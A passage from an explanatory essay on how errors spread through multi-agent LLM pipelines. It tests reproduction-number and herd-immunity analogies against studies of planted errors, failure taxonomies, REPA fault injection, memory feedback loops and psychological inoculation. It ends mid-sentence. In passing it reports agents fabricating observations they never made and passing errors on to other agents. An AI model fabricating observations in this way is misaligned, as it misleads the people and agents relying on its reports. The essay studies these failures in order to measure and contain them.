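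For natural errors, current methods find the decisive step about half the time at best, and less often in long runs. Some of the shortfall may come from problems with the labels, as the content-filter crashes suggest. Even a method that always found the decisive step would only show where to start counting, because calculating R also requires tracing each later adoption of the error to its sender.

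### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

For Magentic-One, the method found 81 percent of planted errors but only 31 percent of natural ones. Run length explains part of this gap. The natural runs have a median of about 33 steps, and many of the planted runs are much shorter. In planted runs with more than seven agent steps, accuracy fell to 56 percent.

Planted errors may also stand out more than natural ones. When the method flagged a decision as introducing an error, that decision was the decisive one in 59.5 percent of cases in the planted Magentic-One runs, compared with 11.9 percent in Who&When. Natural runs may contain more mistakes that don't affect the outcome, but planting can also leave artefacts. In 636 of 811 planted Magentic-One runs, the system's progress log contained information that identified the altered step, so Guo and colleagues removed it before testing.

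Experiments on spread usually plant a false statement, such as a wrong figure or an outdated notice. But in Wang and colleagues' traces, the most common origin of error, at 42 percent, was a bad decision by an agent that had adequate information. Another 26 percent were fabrications, where an agent asserted something it had never observed. A later agent can check a wrong figure against its source, but a poor decision about where to search may leave no false statement to check.

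Whether an agent corrects an error also depends on where the error seems to come from. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, describe an experiment that presented identical wrong claims either as a model's own reasoning or as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Models explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the claims were attributed to one of the other sources rather than to the model itself. An agent may therefore be more likely to challenge an error that a researcher has put in its input than one it made itself. If so, the first agent would stop planted errors more often than natural ones.

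### Why failed runs can't give R

Large collections of failures might seem to solve the problem of realism. The best-known catalogue is MAST, short for Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed it from 150 traces and then applied it to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. It has 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of results. Human experts applied the final definitions consistently, with a kappa of 0.88. (Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement.)

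MAST labels give the type of failure but don't record who passed an error to whom. Wang and colleagues gave 44 of their runs the label "incorrect verification". Of these, 16 began with a bad decision, 16 with a fabrication, 6 with a corrupted handoff, 4 with a misread observation and 2 with a defective brief.

We also can't tell from failures alone which labels matter. In *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), agents built on Gemini-3-Flash repeated steps in 71 percent of failed runs, but also in 59 percent of successful ones. Incorrect verification occurred in 66 percent of failed runs, but in only 14 percent of successful ones. Someone who saw only the failures would probably conclude that repetition was the bigger problem.

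The lack of successful runs is even more damaging for R. Imagine 160 runs of a five-agent chain, each with an error in the first agent's output. Each later agent has a 50 percent chance of adopting the error if its predecessor's output contains it, and the run fails only if the last agent adopts it. On average, the error reaches the second agent's output in 80 runs, the third's in 40, the fourth's in 20 and the fifth's in 10. In the 10 failed runs, the error got through all four handoffs, so the adoption rate appears to be 100 percent, with 40 adoptions from 40 exposures. The true rate is 50 percent, because there were 150 adoptions from 300 exposures across all 160 runs.

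The failed runs would have shown 100 percent even if the true rate had been 20 or 90 percent, so the rate can't be estimated from them, however many are collected. The bias may be less complete in networks with several paths, but failed runs will still leave out errors that died out early and errors that every agent adopted but that didn't affect the final answer.

Researchers who plant errors know how many there were. However, *ReCast* (2026) explains that *Who&When Pro* keeps only the planted errors that turned a success into a failure. This makes sense for a test of failure attribution, but it removes the errors that did not change the outcome in this way, which a calculation of R would need.

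### What a sound count requires

A researcher measuring R must choose the false claim and write down what counts as adopting it before anyone sees the outputs. Rodrigues had to withdraw a claim of contamination because the original count included agents that had merely reported a teammate's error.

Each run with the error needs a matching run without it. Suppose 40 of 200 agents send deliveries from Hull after reading the erroneous sentence that Leeds has closed, and 10 of 200 do so without it. The error then accounts for about 30 of the 40. The matching run should contain a harmless sentence of similar length in its place, since any extra text might change what a model writes.

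Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that claims about why an agent failed should rest on comparisons in which a researcher saves the state of a run partway through, changes only the history that the agent sees, and lets the run continue. They also tested, without a language model, whether restored runs match the original. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. The restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 states when the failure rate was 5 percent, and in 20 when it was 20 percent. This happened because the saved states left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined when tools failed. All the copies of a state agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would have missed the fault. Once they saved the position too, every restored run matched the original.

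Exact replay may not be possible for models that run on a provider's servers, and even a perfect pair of runs gives only one observation, so the count needs many repetitions. If each affected agent has five readers that decide independently, and the true R is 1.2, an estimate from 20 runs has a 95 percent margin of error of about ±0.42, which is too wide to tell whether R is above one. Reducing the margin to ±0.2 takes about 90 runs, and these should cover a variety of tasks if the result is to apply to more than one task.

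Researchers must then label all these outputs, and they often use a language model to do it. Small labelling errors can move R across the threshold of one. Suppose an agent has five readers and, on average, 18 percent of them adopt an error, so R is 0.9. A model that recognises 90 percent of adoptions and wrongly flags 5 percent of other outputs will flag 20.3 percent of all outputs, which gives an R of 1.015. Researchers who have measured both error rates against human labels can calculate the true rate: (0.203 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.18.

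A single accuracy score isn't enough for this correction. Cemri and colleagues' automated annotator agreed with experts on 94 percent of labels, but it found only 77 percent of the failure modes the experts marked. Mistakes may also be biased. *Verifying the Verifiers*, which studied failures on a software engineering benchmark, found that weaker models too often attributed an agent's failure to the task. Its best judge, which could run the code, reached a kappa of 0.833, compared with 0.929 between human annotators.

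The researcher also needs to record every exposure, including those that didn't lead to adoption. Niu and colleagues did this by noting when an exposed agent gave the right answer or said it was unsure. If 20 affected agents cause 20 new adoptions, R is 1 whether those adoptions came from 40 exposures or 400. With 40 exposures, half of the agents that received the error adopted it, and better checking might help. With 400, only one in 20 did, and the designer might help more by reducing the number of agents that read each message.

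## Does one number predict what a system will do?

Suppose a researcher has solved these counting problems and knows how likely each agent is to adopt an error from each of the others. The standard next step is to put these probabilities in a next-generation matrix and use its spectral radius, the long-run growth factor, as R. R is zero for any system without loops, such as the five-agent chain earlier, whatever the probabilities are.

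### Every one-way pipeline has an R of zero

Take a chain of four agents in which each affected agent has a 0.9 chance of passing the error to the next. The next-generation matrix is:

| New cases in | From agent 1 | From agent 2 | From agent 3 | From agent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

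If agent 1 starts with the error, applying the matrix K once gives 0.9 expected cases in agent 2, a second application gives 0.81 in agent 3, and a third gives 0.729 in agent 4. A fourth gives zero, because no agent reads agent 4's output. An error that starts at a later agent reaches zero in fewer applications, so K⁴ turns any starting mix of cases into zero. If λ is an eigenvalue of K, then Kv = λv for some nonzero mix v, so K⁴v = λ⁴v. Since K⁴ is zero, λ must be zero, and so must R.

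On average, though, the error reaches 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.44 of the three later agents. If the chance per handoff were 0.1, it would reach an average of only 0.11 agents, and R would still be zero.

R is also zero for any other arrangement with no path back, however many links it has. Suppose each of the four agents reads everything that earlier agents wrote, and each affected agent it reads has an independent 0.9 chance of passing on the error. The error then reaches 2.88 of the three later agents on average, but R is still zero.

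The codeword trials by Xie and colleagues provide a real example. In their one-way chain of five agents, the fitted chance of adopting the codeword was 0.92 and the chance of dropping it was 0.005. Their formula gives an R of 0.92 × 0 / 0.005 = 0, yet 92 percent of the agents had the codeword after five rounds. We can calculate R in the same way for the other arrangements they fitted:

| Arrangement | Chance of adoption | Chance of dropping | Spectral radius of network | R | Agents with the codeword at the end |
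|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 0 | 92.0% |
| Chain with some two-way links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 1 to 1.73 | 42.5 to 73.6 | 82.3% |
| Star | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | No value (division by zero) | 100% |
| Mesh | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 59.2 | 98.2% |

In the second row, Xie and colleagues made randomly chosen links two-way. The spectral radius depends on which links they changed, but a single two-way link is enough to raise it from 0 to 1. R therefore rises from 0 to at least 42.5, yet the codeword reached slightly fewer agents than in the one-way chain. With 20 trials per arrangement, that drop may be chance, but R clearly predicts the last column poorly.

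Xie and colleagues recommend a simpler test for systems whose agents rarely drop a claim, but it doesn't help either. For the one-way chain, 0.92 × 0 is less than 0.005, so the test predicts no early growth.

### Long-run growth and short-run reach

A pipeline designer wants to know how far an error will spread in the next three or four generations. Even for diseases, spread over so few generations can differ from what long-run growth would suggest.

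*What R0 Deletes* (Sanchez, 2026) gives an example with two groups of people. On average, each case in group 2 causes 2 cases in group 1 and 0.6 in its own group, while each case in group 1 causes 0.3, all in group 1. R is 0.6, so the disease dies out. But one case in group 2 leads to an average of 2.6 cases in the next generation, 2.16 in the second and 1.48 in the third. Over all generations, it leads to an average of 8.6 further cases, compared with 1.5 in a uniform population with the same R.

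Sanchez calls this example a caricature and finds that the effect is small for real human contacts. In estimated contact patterns for 177 countries, the worst-case growth over one generation was at most 1.26 times R, compared with 3.5 times in the example. One likely reason is that human contact mostly runs both ways, so if you can infect a colleague, the colleague can usually infect you. Messages in an agent pipeline run only one way, so a gap between growth and reach is normal for pipelines, though it is unusual for human diseases.

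The spread of cholera along river networks is a closer comparison. Gatto, Trevisin and colleagues (2025) include models of it in *Epidemicity conditions in spatial models of infectious diseases*, which reviews outbreaks that occur even though R is below one. They use a second measure alongside R, the *epidemicity index*, which is the largest growth in total infections that any starting point can produce in one step. For models that advance in steps, it is the largest column total of the matrix that takes the system from one step to the next.

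In Xie and colleagues' one-way chain, an affected agent keeps the codeword with probability 0.995 and passes it on with probability 0.92, so one affected agent becomes 1.915 affected agents on average after a round. This number, the epidemicity index, is well above one even though the long-run growth factor of the same matrix is 0.995. A designer can tell from the two numbers together that the codeword can spread widely before it fades. But the index covers only one round, so it would be 1.915 for a chain of five agents or of fifty.

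Growth factors can also mislead because R follows a single seed error, while agents may make new mistakes at every stage. *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) compared a chain with a star and a mesh over 100 trials. The chain had the smallest spectral radius and should have been the most stable, but it built up about twice as much error as the others, and the full ranking was the reverse of the prediction. A ranking of only three arrangements is weak evidence, but the paper's explanation is plausible: each agent added its own random deviations, and the spectral radius describes only how an existing disturbance grows.

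### When the threshold matters again

Jamshidi uses the spectral radius as a test of stability, which makes sense if an error can return to agents it has already passed through. According to *From neurons to epidemics* (2016), feedback loops keep a spreading process going indefinitely in directed networks. *The connection between non-normality and trophic coherence in directed graphs* (2024) explains that a rumour or disease may reach most of a network with few loops and then disappear, but may persist in a network with many loops even if it reaches only part of it.

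Suppose the last agent in the chain of four reports back to the first, and agents can drop an error and adopt it again later. R is now 0.9. If the agents keep running indefinitely, one seed error leads to an average of nine further adoptions before the error dies out, counting repeat adoptions by the same agent. If the last agent also reports back to the third, R rises to 1.14, and the error may never die out.

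Most real loops have a fixed limit on the number of rounds. If the simple loop stops after each agent has had three turns, the average falls from nine adoptions to 6.2. The threshold therefore matters most for systems that run until some condition is met, however many rounds that takes.

Retries can also create loops. If a reviewer sends a failed draft back for revision, an earlier agent may read the error and build on it again. Discarding the draft and starting again from the original request instead removes the error.

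The most open-ended loop is a memory that agents keep from one task to the next, since new tasks keep reading from it. Here it makes sense to treat each faulty record as a case. Suppose that four later tasks retrieve each faulty record, 40 percent of those tasks repeat the mistake, and the system saves 75 percent of the faulty results as new records. R is then 4 × 0.4 × 0.75 = 1.2, so the number of faulty records will tend to grow while the system runs. If the system saved only 60 percent of the faulty results, R would be 0.96 and the error would eventually fade.

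*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes this cycle. An agent retrieves a faulty record as an example, makes a mistake because of it, and stores the result for later tasks. When the experimenters added noise to the initial memory of the agent AgentDriver, its performance fell rapidly within 500 tasks, even when the memory was fixed. Faulty records can't multiply in a fixed memory, so R was effectively zero there too, and repeated use of the original records was enough to lower performance.

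*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle called *error reproduction*. An agent draws a general rule from its past work, acts on it, and then draws new rules from the results. A wrong rule can therefore persist even after no agent uses the original version. The paper's alternative stores only what the agent did and how it turned out, and generates new guidance for each task. It had a higher overall success rate on unseen tasks than the other memory designs tested.

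Such cases are hard to count because a researcher who looked only at outputs would miss an error that an agent had stored but not yet used. *When Errors Become Memories* (2026) found that errors could last for several turns of a conversation, mainly through updates to the model's memory, and that some remained without showing in its responses.

### No sharp break at one

Even where loops give R a meaning, a small network doesn't switch from safe to unsafe when R passes one. Niu and colleagues ran their model of exposure, adoption and correction 21,000 times on simulated networks of 32 agents. The simulations used no language models, so the adoption rates were exactly those the researchers set. They varied each agent's number of neighbours from 8 to 30 and the chance that an exposed agent adopts a claim from one-sixth to two-thirds. They counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents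 adopted the claim.

The first two columns of the table show some of their results for networks in which every link carries the same amount of exposure. The other columns show what standard formulas give for an unlimited population with the same rates.

| R | At least 7 of 32 agents adopt (simulated) | At least 7 adopt, unlimited population | Claim never dies out, unlimited population |
|---|---|---|---|
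| 0.64 | 4.6% | 8.8% | 0% |
| 1.20 | 19.6% | 30.0% | 16.7% |
| 1.28 | 26.6% | 32.8% | 21.9% |
| 2.40 | 58.4% | 59.4% | 58.3% |

Only the last column has a threshold at R = 1. The chance that a claim never dies out is zero when R is one or less, and 1 − 1/R above that. The chance that a claim reaches seven agents has no such threshold, even in an unlimited population, because the claim can still die out afterward.

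For a designer with 32 agents, the simulated results are the relevant ones. About one claim in 22 reached seven agents even with an R of 0.64, which seems safe, and only one in five did with an R of 1.2, which seems dangerous.

Networks with the same R also behaved differently. In half of the simulations, each sender divided a fixed amount of exposure among its readers, so R did not depend on the number of neighbours. When R was 1.2, the share of runs with an outbreak ranged from 15.8 to 28.2 percent, depending on how many neighbours each agent had. Each figure comes from 500 runs and has a margin of error of about 3 to 4 percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole range.

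Niu and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold is exact for equations that track average probabilities, and that they expect outbreak probabilities in a finite network to vary smoothly with R. In a system of this size, an R of 0.95 would therefore carry much the same risk as an R of 1.05, although a rule based on the threshold would approve the first and reject the second.

### The same average with a different risk

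R is an average, so it doesn't show how much individual cases differ. Lloyd-Smith and colleagues (2005), in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence*, made this point with SARS, which spread partly through "superspreading events" in which certain people infected unusually many others. COVID-19 seems to have spread unevenly too. *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* estimated that about 10 percent of cases may have caused 80 percent of transmission.

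Two large populations of agents can both have an R of 1.2 but differ in how likely an error is to persist. In the first, each affected agent has 12 readers, and each reader has a 10 percent chance of adopting the error. In the second, one affected agent in ten convinces all 12 of its readers, perhaps because it writes the plan that they follow, and the other nine convince nobody. The chance that a single seed error never dies out is about 34 percent in the first population and 3.4 percent in the second.

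In the second population, an error usually doesn't spread, but when it does, it reaches 12 more agents at once. This population is also harder to test, because a researcher who planted an error in ten randomly chosen agents would have a 35 percent chance of seeing no spread at all and estimating R as zero. Variation also matters when R is less than one, since large outbreaks can still occur, as *Quantifying superspreading for COVID-19 using Poisson mixture distributions* notes.

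The spread of an error among agents may be easier to predict than the spread of a disease among people. Epidemiologists often can't tell in advance who will be a superspreader, but in an agent system, much of the variation comes from each agent's position and role, which the designer chose. The designer can therefore estimate the effect of an error at each agent separately and has little reason to average the estimates.

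### Adding up the paths

The best-developed alternative to a single number is Yu and colleagues' REPA (Response-Aware Error Propagation among Agents). It measures how each agent responds to errors in its input, then combines these responses to predict the effect on the final output.

The measurements come from fault injection, which compares an original run with a matching run that contains a planted error. A language model scores, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output change between the two runs. It gives separate scores for factual errors, hallucinations, faithfulness to the source and relevance to the task. These changes aren't always mistakes, since the original run may be wrong and the planted error may lead an agent to correct something.

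Yu and colleagues then fit two sets of numbers for each agent. The first describes how differences in earlier agents' messages change the agent's input, and the second describes how differences in that input change the agent's output. The fit allows one kind of error to lead to another, so a factual error in the input can produce an irrelevant answer.

REPA starts its prediction from the difference measured where the error enters, then works through the agents in order. It uses each agent's predicted output as the next agent's input, so it needs no measurements from later in the workflow.

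Suppose a researcher agent sends its findings to two analysts, who both report to a writer. The first analyst passes on 70 percent of a difference in its input, and the second passes on 20 percent. The writer passes on 50 percent of any difference in the first analyst's report and 40 percent of any difference in the second's. A difference of 1 in the findings produces a difference of 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.43 in the final report. Halving the share the first analyst passes on would reduce this to 0.26, while halving the second's share would reduce it only to 0.39.

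In matrix form, the calculation adds up paths of every length:

S = I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ

W holds the effect of each agent on each of its direct readers, and L is the number of links in the longest path. The identity matrix I stands for the path of length zero, which is the error's effect on the agent where it starts. Every power of W above L is zero, for the same reason that K⁴ was zero in the chain of four. This property made R useless for a pipeline, but it makes the sum finite and exact. For the chain of four, the sum is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 ≈ 3.44 affected agents, counting the first.

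REPA treats a loop with a known number of rounds as a longer pipeline, so the sum also works for these loops, whether or not errors eventually die out.

### Good rankings, rough magnitudes

Yu and colleagues tested REPA on three models from the Qwen family in six workflows, including a sequence, a debate, a hierarchy and a mesh. The questions came mainly from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer requires information from several Wikipedia articles. They compared REPA with three simpler methods that predict the effect on the final output directly from the planted error. The simplest multiplies the size of the error by a single number. The second uses a separate multiplier for each kind of error, and the third also allows one kind to affect another.

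The table shows the range across the three models. A rank correlation of 1 means that a method put all the conditions in the right order, from least to most affected. The average error uses the same 0-to-1 scale as the judge's scores.

| Method | Rank correlation with observed effect | Average error in predicted size |
|---|---|---|
| Single multiplier | 0.04–0.27 | 0.27–0.29 |
| One multiplier per kind of error | 0.09–0.44 | 0.26–0.28 |
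| Direct matrix | 0.36–0.58 | 0.25–0.26 |
| REPA | 0.83–0.85 | 0.22–0.24 |

REPA was much better at ranking conditions, but only slightly better at predicting the size of the effect. An average error of more than 0.2 is large on a scale that ends at 1. A designer could reasonably use REPA to choose the more robust of two workflows, but not to show that either one meets a fixed limit.

The comparison doesn't directly test R, because the single multiplier is not a reproduction number. Yu and colleagues also didn't test Jamshidi's or Niu and colleagues' measures, which they say predict different things. But like R, the multiplier has the same value wherever the error enters a given workflow, so it can't distinguish an error that one agent reads from one that all the agents read.

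When Yu and colleagues put a factual error in the shared task input, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. When they gave the same kind of error to only one agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. The largest model was the most accurate without planted errors, but it still lost 21 to 33 points in the multi-agent workflows when the error was in the shared input. The drop also depended on the workflow. With the 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell from 38 to 8 percent in the mesh, but only from 34 to 28 percent in the feedback loop.

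An error in the shared input can affect every agent without any of them passing it on. A count of transmissions could therefore be close to zero in the runs with the most damage.

### Can we trust the judge?

REPA's predictions and the results it has to match both come from a language model's scores, so those scores need to be accurate. Yu and colleagues checked candidate judges on 200 pairs of answers, using GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 as the reference. The two reference models agreed closely on changes in factual errors, with a concordance of 0.93 (1 means identical scores). They agreed less closely on hallucinations, at 0.75, and their judgments of faithfulness to the source were less consistent.

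The leading low-cost candidates had a concordance with this reference of 0.87 for factual errors and 0.60 for hallucinations, and Yu and colleagues chose one of them, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The reference used no human labels, so the check only measures agreement between models, which could also agree because they make the same mistake.

The check also doesn't cover the scores behind the main rank correlations, which came from an older procedure in which the judge compared the two runs directly. The judge also received information about the planted error, with instructions not to treat it as evidence. This may have made its scores more regular than the agents' behaviour was. It probably matters less for comparing the four methods, since they all used the same scores, but the correlation might be lower than 0.84 with a judge that doesn't know where the error is.

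### Other subjects and other faults

To see whether the results held for other subjects, Yu and colleagues built a benchmark called ErrPropBench-10. Its 1,500 questions are divided equally among ten subjects: three question-answering datasets, including HotpotQA, and seven topics such as DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. The average rank correlation was 0.81. Eight of the ten subjects reached at least 0.82, but the lowest was 0.50.

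Errors in the predicted size varied far more, from 0.02 to 0.49. For DNA, REPA had a rank correlation of 0.93 and an average error of 0.02. For photosynthesis, the correlation was nearly as high, at 0.82, but the average error was 0.39. Predictions tended to be more accurate in subjects where the model answered more questions correctly, but the model did equally well on DNA and the Roman Empire, and the average error for the Roman Empire was 0.32. A designer would therefore have to check the predicted sizes for each subject before relying on them.

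A separate version of REPA traces a fault back to its source. Yu and colleagues disabled one agent by making it return only a placeholder, then tried to identify it from the changes in all the agents' outputs. Choosing the agent with the largest change was right 43 percent of the time. REPA, which first subtracted the change that earlier agents could explain, was right 77 percent of the time. When they used REPA to decide which agent's instructions to restore, the system's accuracy rose from about 17 to 31 percent, close to the intact system's 32 percent.

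The results are encouraging, but a missing answer is much easier to notice than a plausible wrong one. The method also needs a healthy run of the same task for comparison, which a developer investigating a real failure may not have.

REPA takes more work than calculating a single R. Yu and colleagues suggest about 100 measurements per agent because, in their tests, estimates varied about a fifth as much with 100 measurements as with five. They tested only fixed workflows built on models from one family. If agents choose their own tools or decide whom to consult, the paths may change from one task to the next, and a sum over previously measured paths may not apply.

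### When single-agent measurements carry over

Other researchers have also predicted group behaviour from measurements of single agents. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) studied agents that decide whether to share posts on political topics such as migration. It measured how an agent's decision depends on the post, how many of the agent's contacts have shared it, and how many contacts the agent has. Simulations based on these measurements closely matched what whole populations of agents did, with small deviations for two posts.

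This success partly reflects the simplicity of the task. Each agent made a yes-or-no decision, had no memory, and responded only to the three things measured. The predictions got worse when the simulations used an average response that ignored each agent's total number of contacts, except in a network where every agent had seven. The error grew as the number of contacts varied more between agents.

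*Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026) had a more mixed result. It used single-agent measurements to predict when a group would stop settling on a wrong answer as its members read more of one another's messages. Groups of agents can have real tipping points, but these depended on how the claim was worded and how many messages each agent read. In a second model, the tipping points matched the predictions.

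However, a blind prediction for the first model failed. One of the measurements was how much support an agent needed before it accepted a claim, and the value from one set of claims was wrong for another. When each claim had its own value, the same calculation reproduced most of the outcomes, but the predicted share of agents was still off by 5 to 17 percentage points, and one claim didn't fit. An adoption rate measured with one false claim may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate for another, even with the same agents in the same arrangement.

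## Can enough checking give an agent system herd immunity?

Herd immunity stops a disease from spreading even though some people are still susceptible. A designer might hope to contain errors the same way, by checking the inputs of only some agents. Whether this works depends on how reliable the checks are and, in most agent systems, on which agents they cover.

### How much checking the formula requires

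Suppose a perfect check protects a share p of the agents. If messages go to random agents, a share p of the adoptions no longer happen, which lowers the reproduction number from R to R(1 − p). The error stops sustaining itself when this equals one:

R(1 − p) = 1, so p = 1 − 1/R

A check that works only with probability e prevents a share e × p of the adoptions, so the required coverage is higher:

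p = (1 − 1/R) / e

| R | Chance that a check works | Share of agents to check |
|---|---|---|
| 1.67 | 100% | 40% |
| 1.67 | 50% | 80% |
| 5 | 75% | 107%, which is impossible |

In the last case, checking every agent lowers R only to 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. No amount of coverage is enough when e is below 1 − 1/R, so the designer would need a check that works more than 80 percent of the time.

Niu and colleagues measured an R of 1.67 when each of six agents read all the others. Protecting 40 percent of the agents would lower R to 1.0, which means one other agent would still adopt the error on average. One more agent hardly matters in a population of thousands, but in a system of six it is a fifth of the agents at risk.

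The formula also makes three assumptions that agent systems often break.

*Random mixing* means that it doesn't matter which agents the designer checks. In the five-agent star from earlier, R is 1.1, so the formula requires 9 percent coverage, and protecting any one agent should be more than enough. Protecting an outer agent lowers R to 0.95, but a mistake by the hub still misleads 1.65 others on average. Protecting the hub lowers R to zero, because an outer agent's error can't get past the hub.

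*Independent checks* succeed or fail separately. Suppose 80 percent of agents have a check that catches half of errors (e = 0.5). If the checks are independent, they should lower R from 1.67 to 1. If they all catch the same half of errors, R falls to 0.33 for those errors but stays at 1.67 for the rest.

*Lasting protection* means that a checked agent stays protected. In Niu and colleagues' model, agents can later lose their evidence against a claim. If they keep it for ten rounds on average, and each unprotected agent checks about once every 15 rounds, 40 percent of agents will be protected at any time. To protect 80 percent, unprotected agents would have to check once every 2.5 rounds.

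### The attempt to immunise people against misinformation

Psychologists have tried to apply herd immunity to false beliefs in people. *Psychological inoculation* warns people that someone may try to mislead them and shows them a weakened example, so that they recognise real attempts later. In *Creating psychological vaccine to protect against fake COVID news*, van der Linden and Roozenbeek (2021) argued that fake news would spread less far if enough people gained this immunity. In *A psychological vaccine against misinformation*, an edited extract from a 2023 book, van der Linden says the "ultimate question" is whether enough people can be inoculated to reach herd immunity.

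*Psychological inoculation can reduce susceptibility to misinformation in large rational agent networks* (Pilditch, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2022) explores this by simulating citizens who receive claims from broadcasters and from one another, reject those in which they notice signs of manipulation, and update their beliefs on the rest. Training made citizens better at noticing the signs. When 60 percent of citizens were trained at the start, a biased broadcaster influenced the population less than it did without training. Training three groups of 20 percent at different times worked less well, because many citizens had settled on a belief before their turn.

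Pilditch and colleagues call the results a proof in principle and describe 60 percent coverage as "probably optimistic". In the main conditions they trained either 60 percent of citizens or nobody, so the results can't show where a threshold lies. The biased broadcaster also spoke to everyone directly, so immune neighbours couldn't shield a person from its message. Most very popular items on Twitter spread in much the same way.

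The simulated training wore off within about six of the 25 rounds, but protection lasted because trained citizens passed their training on to others. They did so at a fixed rate of 5 percent, which was an assumption of the model.

The effect of training people to resist misinformation also fades. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five trials with 11,759 participants. The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who had no training.

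| Training | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the scientific consensus on climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| *Bad News*, a game in which players spread fake news | 0.78 | 0.24, not significant | Not significant | Not significant |
| Short video about emotional manipulation | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.44 |

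The 0.44 figure is for a booster video that reminded people how to spot the technique. Showing the original video again gave 0.25. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes that effects last at least a week, and three months or more with boosters.

An effect of 0.3 means that about 62 percent of trained people do better than the average untrained person, compared with 50 percent if the training did nothing. The e in the formula is a different quantity, the chance that training stops someone from adopting a claim and passing it on. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience to and reduces willingness to share vaccine misinformation* (Appel, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to e by measuring willingness to share, though people don't always do what they say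 they would. If training reduced actual spread by 20 percent per person, training 60 percent of the population would lower R by 12 percent, which would bring it below 1 only if it started below about 1.14.

Even 60 percent would be hard to reach. In a survey reported in *Inoculation hesitancy* (Johnson and Madsen, 2024), people rated themselves only moderately likely to take part in psychological inoculation. They thought they were better than average at detecting misinformation and that others would benefit more. Maertens and colleagues themselves warn that the comparison with vaccines can mislead, because psychological inoculation generally protects people less and wears off faster.

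### Better judgement or more distrust?

Critics also question what inoculation improves. Before training, someone might reject 60 percent of false headlines and 20 percent of true ones. After training, they might reject 75 percent of the false ones and 35 percent of the true ones. They catch more misinformation only because they have become more suspicious of headlines in general, and they are no better at telling true from false.

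Early studies of *Bad News* often reported how people rated false headlines without separating greater suspicion from better discrimination between true and false headlines. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) describe a reanalysis by two of them in which all but two experiments showed more suspicion and no improvement in discrimination. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (2023) reached a similar conclusion from new data.

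One of the two exceptions was a trial with 1,002 participants in India, where discrimination improved by 0.45 standard deviations. But the trial used one set of headlines for everyone before the game and another for everyone afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the test with 150 Indian participants, swapping the two sets for about half of them, and found no significant change in discrimination and no significant rise in suspicion. This is evidence against the benefit, but it doesn't confirm the harm. The trial was also too small to detect effects much below 0.3.

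Proponents replied with a much larger analysis. *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2026) combined 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos both made people better at telling misinformation from reliable information, without making them more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, finds this persuasive but points out that all the experiments came from the same extended research group. If they shared a flaw, such as fake headlines that were unusually easy to spot, adding more of them would not correct it.

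Stafford also cites *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024) as independent support for the critics. That work found more scepticism of accurate information after fact-checking, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation, but these are different from inoculation.

Inoculation probably helps people a little for a few weeks, at least with material like that in its proponents' experiments. Nobody has shown that it stops misinformation from spreading through a real population. If it does increase general suspicion, the harm could be serious. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) reviewed studies with 194,438 participants and found that people already make more mistakes by doubting true news than by believing false news.

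A check on agents can have the same fault. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 claims that agents exchange are false, and a check blocks 75 percent of false claims and 10 percent of true ones. It blocks 15 false claims and 98 true ones, but the formula for herd immunity includes only the blocked false claims.

### Checks between the stages of a pipeline

The formula also fails for a simple pipeline. Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline had fewer than one new adoption per handoff, so the formula implies that no checking is needed. Yet most of the 346 planted errors reached the final report.

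Singh and Pawar created these errors by changing dollar amounts by 15 to 40 percent and percentages by 3 to 12 points. They first tested how easily two detectors could find the errors at each stage. GPT-4o looked for suspicious claims without access to the filings, while a simple program compared the numbers with reference values.

| Output examined | GPT-4o | Comparison with reference values | Either |
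|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

They attribute the fall to the facts changing form, since a wrong cost is easier to look up than a sentence about "cost headwinds." This is plausible, but later agents may also have left some errors out, making them undetectable. In a second version of the pipeline, built on a different model, about 39 percent of the errors had disappeared from the final report without any checking. The fall from 72.0 to 50.9 percent therefore probably overstates how much harder it is to detect an error that remains in the prose.

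Singh and Pawar used this second version to compare three ways of checking, all with a program that matched numbers against reference values:

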